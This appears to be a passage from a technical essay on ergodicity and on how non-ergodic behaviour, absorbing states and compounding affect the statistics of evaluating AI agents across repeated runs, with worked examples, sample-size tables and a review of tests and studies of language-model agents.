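An absorbing state is one that a process can't leave, such as bankruptcy or the loss of a database that has no backup. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1 percent chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. On average, the direct route earns about 89 points on a first trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always goes direct has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 trips.

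The direct route looks better only because the comparison stops after one trip. Over 23 trips or more, the safe route also has the higher average total across many robots. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by making each run as long as the intended deployment.

The direct route's rewards are not ergodic by the strict definition, because they average 89 points at first and zero in the long run. They are asymptotically ergodic, because every robot is eventually destroyed. Runs differ permanently only if some avoid ruin forever, as a business might if its savings grow fast enough. Runs in a fixed-length evaluation will differ in either case, because some will have failed and others won't have.

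Memory can lead runs to settle into different behaviour even when nothing goes wrong. Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how. Suppose an agent starts with one favourable note about each of two suppliers. It chooses a supplier with probability proportional to the number of notes in that supplier's favour, then adds another favourable note about the supplier it chose. In every run, the first supplier's share of orders settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The process is stationary, and across runs each order has a 50 percent chance of going to the first supplier.

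Compounding causes a different problem. Landgrebe and Smith take an example from Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1.05, so the average over all players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round. In the long run, almost every player's money shrinks by about 5 percent a round.

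Ranking agents by their mean can therefore favour one that nearly always loses. Suppose two agents start with $100 and play 100 rounds. One stakes everything each time and the other stakes a quarter of its money:

| Share staked | Mean final balance | Median final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $13,150 | $0.52 |
| A quarter | $346 | $186 |

The first agent ends below $100 in about 86 percent of runs. More than half of its mean comes from runs with at least 71 wins, which happen about once in 62,000 runs. Estimating this mean to within 10 percent would take about 8 billion runs by the ordinary formula, even though the variance is finite.

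The logarithm of the balance is easier to estimate. Each win or loss changes it by an amount that doesn't depend on how much money the agent has, so its average growth per round is the same in one long run as over many runs. An evaluator could report this growth rate for an agent that reinvests its profits. It is less likely to be useful for a vending machine business, since the machine's size limits how much profits can compound.

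### What longer runs cannot reduce

The result of request t in run i is the sum of three parts:

Yᵢₜ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here μ is the mean over runs, and aᵢ is the difference between run i's long-term level and that mean. The variance of aᵢ is the between-run variance, τ². The term eᵢₜ is noise within the run, with variance σ² and no correlation between requests.

Averaging T requests divides the variance of the noise by T. It leaves aᵢ unchanged, because aᵢ is the same for every request in the run. The average of one run therefore has variance τ² + σ²/T, and averaging n independent runs divides the whole sum by n:

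Var(mean of n runs) = τ²/n + σ²/(nT)

If the noise is correlated, the long-run value V from the section on single runs replaces σ² when T is large.

For the customer-service agent, τ² is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)², or 0.103, so the between-run standard deviation is 0.32. The average noise variance is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.111. If every run begins with the notes already in place, a half-width of 0.05 takes approximately these numbers of runs:

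| Requests per run | Runs needed | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | 329 |
| 10 | 175 | 1,750 |
| 100 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 158 | 158,000 |

At least 158 runs are needed, however long each run is. If the agent first needs 50 requests to write its notes, each run must include those as well, but there is little reason to make it much longer.

An evaluator who pools the requests will badly underestimate the uncertainty. Pooling treats five runs of 1,000 requests each as 5,000 independent results, for which the ordinary formula gives a half-width of about 0.013. That is about 22 times too small, because there are only five independent sets of notes.

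### Which methods still work

Independent runs of a fixed length still estimate the mean over runs, even if the agent isn't ergodic or never reaches a steady state. Stopping rules that add runs therefore remain usable if the results have a finite variance. The evaluator has to fix the run length, because runs of 100 and 1,000 requests may have different means if the agent is still changing.

Methods that extend existing runs instead of adding new ones fail in this case. Examples include batch means, ASAP3 and Glynn's rule for a fixed number of parallel runs.

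A small number of runs can still be misleading. The probability that five runs all settle at 0.9 is 0.7⁵, or 0.17. Their averages are then very similar, and with 100 requests per run the t interval is typically about 0.90 ± 0.04. A stopping rule that first checks after five runs would usually end the evaluation there. Even if the evaluator fixes five runs in advance, the nominal 95 percent interval contains 0.69 only about 83 percent of the time. The chance that no run has wrong notes falls below 5 percent at nine runs and below 1 percent at 13, so 13 would be a sensible first batch here.

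### One deployed agent or a thousand

Each run has a success rate of either 0.9 or 0.2, and 0.69 is the average across runs. A company that starts a thousand agents separately would get an overall rate close to 0.69, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. If it copies one agent's notes to all thousand, its overall rate will be either 0.9 or 0.2, as it would be with a single agent.

The agent with the higher mean can therefore be the wrong choice for a company that will deploy only one. Suppose the company needs at least 60 percent of requests resolved, and a competing agent resolves 65 percent in every run. The first agent has a higher mean but a 30 percent chance of falling short. It is better to estimate the share of runs that settle at or above 60 percent. Each run is then a pass or a fail, and estimating a true share of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes about 323 runs.

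If the company can recognise a bad run, it may be able to restart the agent. Once the notes are in place, ten requests are enough to distinguish a good run from a bad one. An agent with the right notes resolves at least six of them 99.8 percent of the time, and one with the wrong notes does so 0.6 percent of the time. The company would need 1.4 starts on average to get an agent with a success rate of 0.9. This works only if the early mistakes do little harm and a fresh start undoes them.

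Sometimes runs differ because the agent is working in different places. Baumann and colleagues imagine deploying their robot in either a small town or a big city, which carry different risks of destruction. The policy with the best average across both places may not be the best in either one, so an evaluator should report the results for each place separately.

### Testing whether runs agree

The simplest check is to measure the spread of run averages as the runs get longer. In an ergodic process the spread shrinks towards zero, and otherwise it levels off at τ. The table compares the customer-service agent with a version that rewrites its notes from scratch about once every 1,000 requests, with a 70 percent chance of getting them right each time. The second agent is ergodic, so every run would eventually average 0.69.

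| Requests per run | Standard deviation, notes never change | Standard deviation, notes rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

At 100 requests per run, the two agents look the same, and no test can distinguish permanent differences between runs from ones that would disappear after much longer runs. Schwartz and Kirstein (2022), in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia*, raise this problem for simulations of financial markets, where researchers often assume ergodicity even though their samples are always finite. The distinction hardly matters to someone who will deploy the agent for 1,000 requests, because the runs differ for the whole deployment.

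An evaluator can also start runs in different states, such as half with empty notes and half with notes from earlier runs, and compare the two groups' later averages. A difference suggests that the starting state still matters. Even if the averages match, each group could contain the same mixture of good and bad runs, so the evaluator needs several runs from each starting state and should plot each run's average separately.

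Vandin and colleagues build on an approach by Grazzini (2012), which compares parts of one long run with many short runs. Grazzini's version uses the Wald-Wolfowitz runs test, in which a "run" is an unbroken streak of identical labels:

1. Divide one long run of the agent into windows and calculate the average of each.
2. Make separate runs with the same number of observations as a window, after deleting any warm-up, and calculate their averages.
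3. Sort all the averages by size and label each with its source, breaking ties at random.
4. Count the streaks of identical labels. Too few streaks mean that the two sets of averages have different distributions.

With 100 windows and 100 separate runs, an ergodic process gives 101 streaks on average, and fewer than 90 is significant at the 5 percent level. For the customer-service agent, if the long run has the right notes and each window covers 100 requests, the expected number of streaks is about 84. The test would detect the problem only about four times in five. The problem would be obvious in a plot, because about 30 of the separate runs would have averages near 0.2. The test also requires far more runs than is practical for most agent evaluations.

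Vandin and colleagues automate a similar comparison with their two steady-state algorithms, autoBM, which extends one run, and autoRD, which makes many:

1. Run both algorithms with the same precision target. If either fails to finish, don't assume a steady state.
2. If the two estimates differ by more than δ, here the full width of the interval, conclude that the process is not ergodic.
3. If they agree, test whether autoRD's run averages follow a normal distribution, as they should approximately do when runs differ only through noise.

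They tried this on a simulated betting market in which one of two traders, determined by chance, eventually wins all the money. The price therefore settles at either 0.2 or 0.5, and an observer reports it with random errors. With δ = 0.01, autoBM estimated the long-run price as 0.498 and autoRD as 0.426. The autoRD estimate implies that about a quarter of runs settled at 0.2. AutoRD needed 2,604 runs, close to the figure of about 2,580 that the variance formula gives for that mixture. In an ergodic version of the market, the estimates were 0.4027 and 0.4035, the run averages passed the normality test, and 210 runs were enough.

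This procedure can miss a rare pattern. If 2 percent of runs settle at a different level, there is a 67 percent chance that autoRD's first 20 runs include none of them. The interval may then be narrow enough to stop, and both algorithms will give the common level. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a pattern that occurs in 5 percent of runs.

The single long run may also settle close to the mean over runs by chance. The normality test is meant to catch such cases, but it can't if the runs' levels are normally distributed. A test of average profit can miss differences between runs that have the same average but very different risks of a large loss. No test can detect a change that would begin only after the runs end, such as a failure when the agent's storage fills up.

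### Evidence on language-model agents

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured how one simple agent moves between states. They gave GPT-5 nano a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1, B as 2 and so on, and asked for another such word. From almost 20,000 answers, they built a graph linking each word to the words the model gave in reply. Of its 645 words, 630 (97.7 percent) belonged to one connected class, in which the model could get from any word to any other. The other 15 words never served as prompts, so there is no data on where they lead.

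Baumann and colleagues' theorem requires a single connected class, so finding one in the word game is some evidence that the game is ergodic. But the model receives only the current word at each step and keeps no notes, so the experiment can't show whether notes would lock it into one pattern of behaviour. Even within a connected class, moving from one part to another might take a very long time.

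Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five different valid words in 20,000 attempts at the same game, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13. Claude soon reached "attitude" from any of its other words, and about 98 percent of its attempts from there were invalid. Such narrow behaviour can still be ergodic, because every starting word leads to the same few words. It would not be ergodic if some starting words led permanently to one group of words and others to a different group.

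The paper is mainly about detailed balance, in which the long-run flow from one state to another equals the flow back. The results are largely consistent with it, but detailed balance doesn't imply ergodicity, because two separate groups of words could each satisfy it without any path between them.

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) argues that language models are not ergodic because the probability of each token depends on the text before it. That dependence alone doesn't establish the conclusion. A series with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring observations also depends on its past, yet every run has the same long-run average because the influence fades. Marín's experiments use three small language models (GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B) and do not test agents that work for long periods.

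A language model that generated text forever could be formally ergodic. Its context length is limited, so the number of possible contexts is finite. Ordinary sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model could eventually get from any context to any other. However, that might take far longer than any deployment, and sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens remove the guarantee. An agent can also make changes outside its context that no later text will undo.

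Runs might also separate when an agent works close to the limit of what it can keep track of, staying below the limit in some runs and crossing it in others. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports such a limit in three controlled environments, where agents worked reliably as they had more to keep track of, until a small further increase made them fail. The experiments varied the difficulty of the task and did not study differences between repeated runs, so this explanation is a conjecture.

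Baumann and colleagues' tutorial gives definitions, proofs and small examples, but no measurements of language-model agents. They note that researchers still lack a principled empirical measure of how non-ergodic typical reinforcement learning benchmarks are. Physicists measure non-ergodicity with the ergodicity breaking parameter, which *Ergodic properties of occupation times in heterogeneous media* (2025) defines through the variance of long-run averages. It equals τ²/μ², which is zero for an ergodic process and about 0.22 for the customer-service agent.

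An evaluator can estimate τ² from ordinary records by subtracting the noise within runs from the variance of the run averages. Suppose an agent runs a business for a year in each of five runs, and the runs' average daily profits have a standard deviation of $40, or a variance of 1,600. If daily profits within each run have a standard deviation of $100 and a correlation of 0.9 from one day to the next, V is 190,000. Noise within the runs accounts for about 190,000/365, or 521, of the 1,600. The remainder is 1,079, so τ is about $33. This estimate is very rough with only five runs, because the true standard deviation of the run averages could plausibly be anything from $24 to $115 if the averages are normally distributed.
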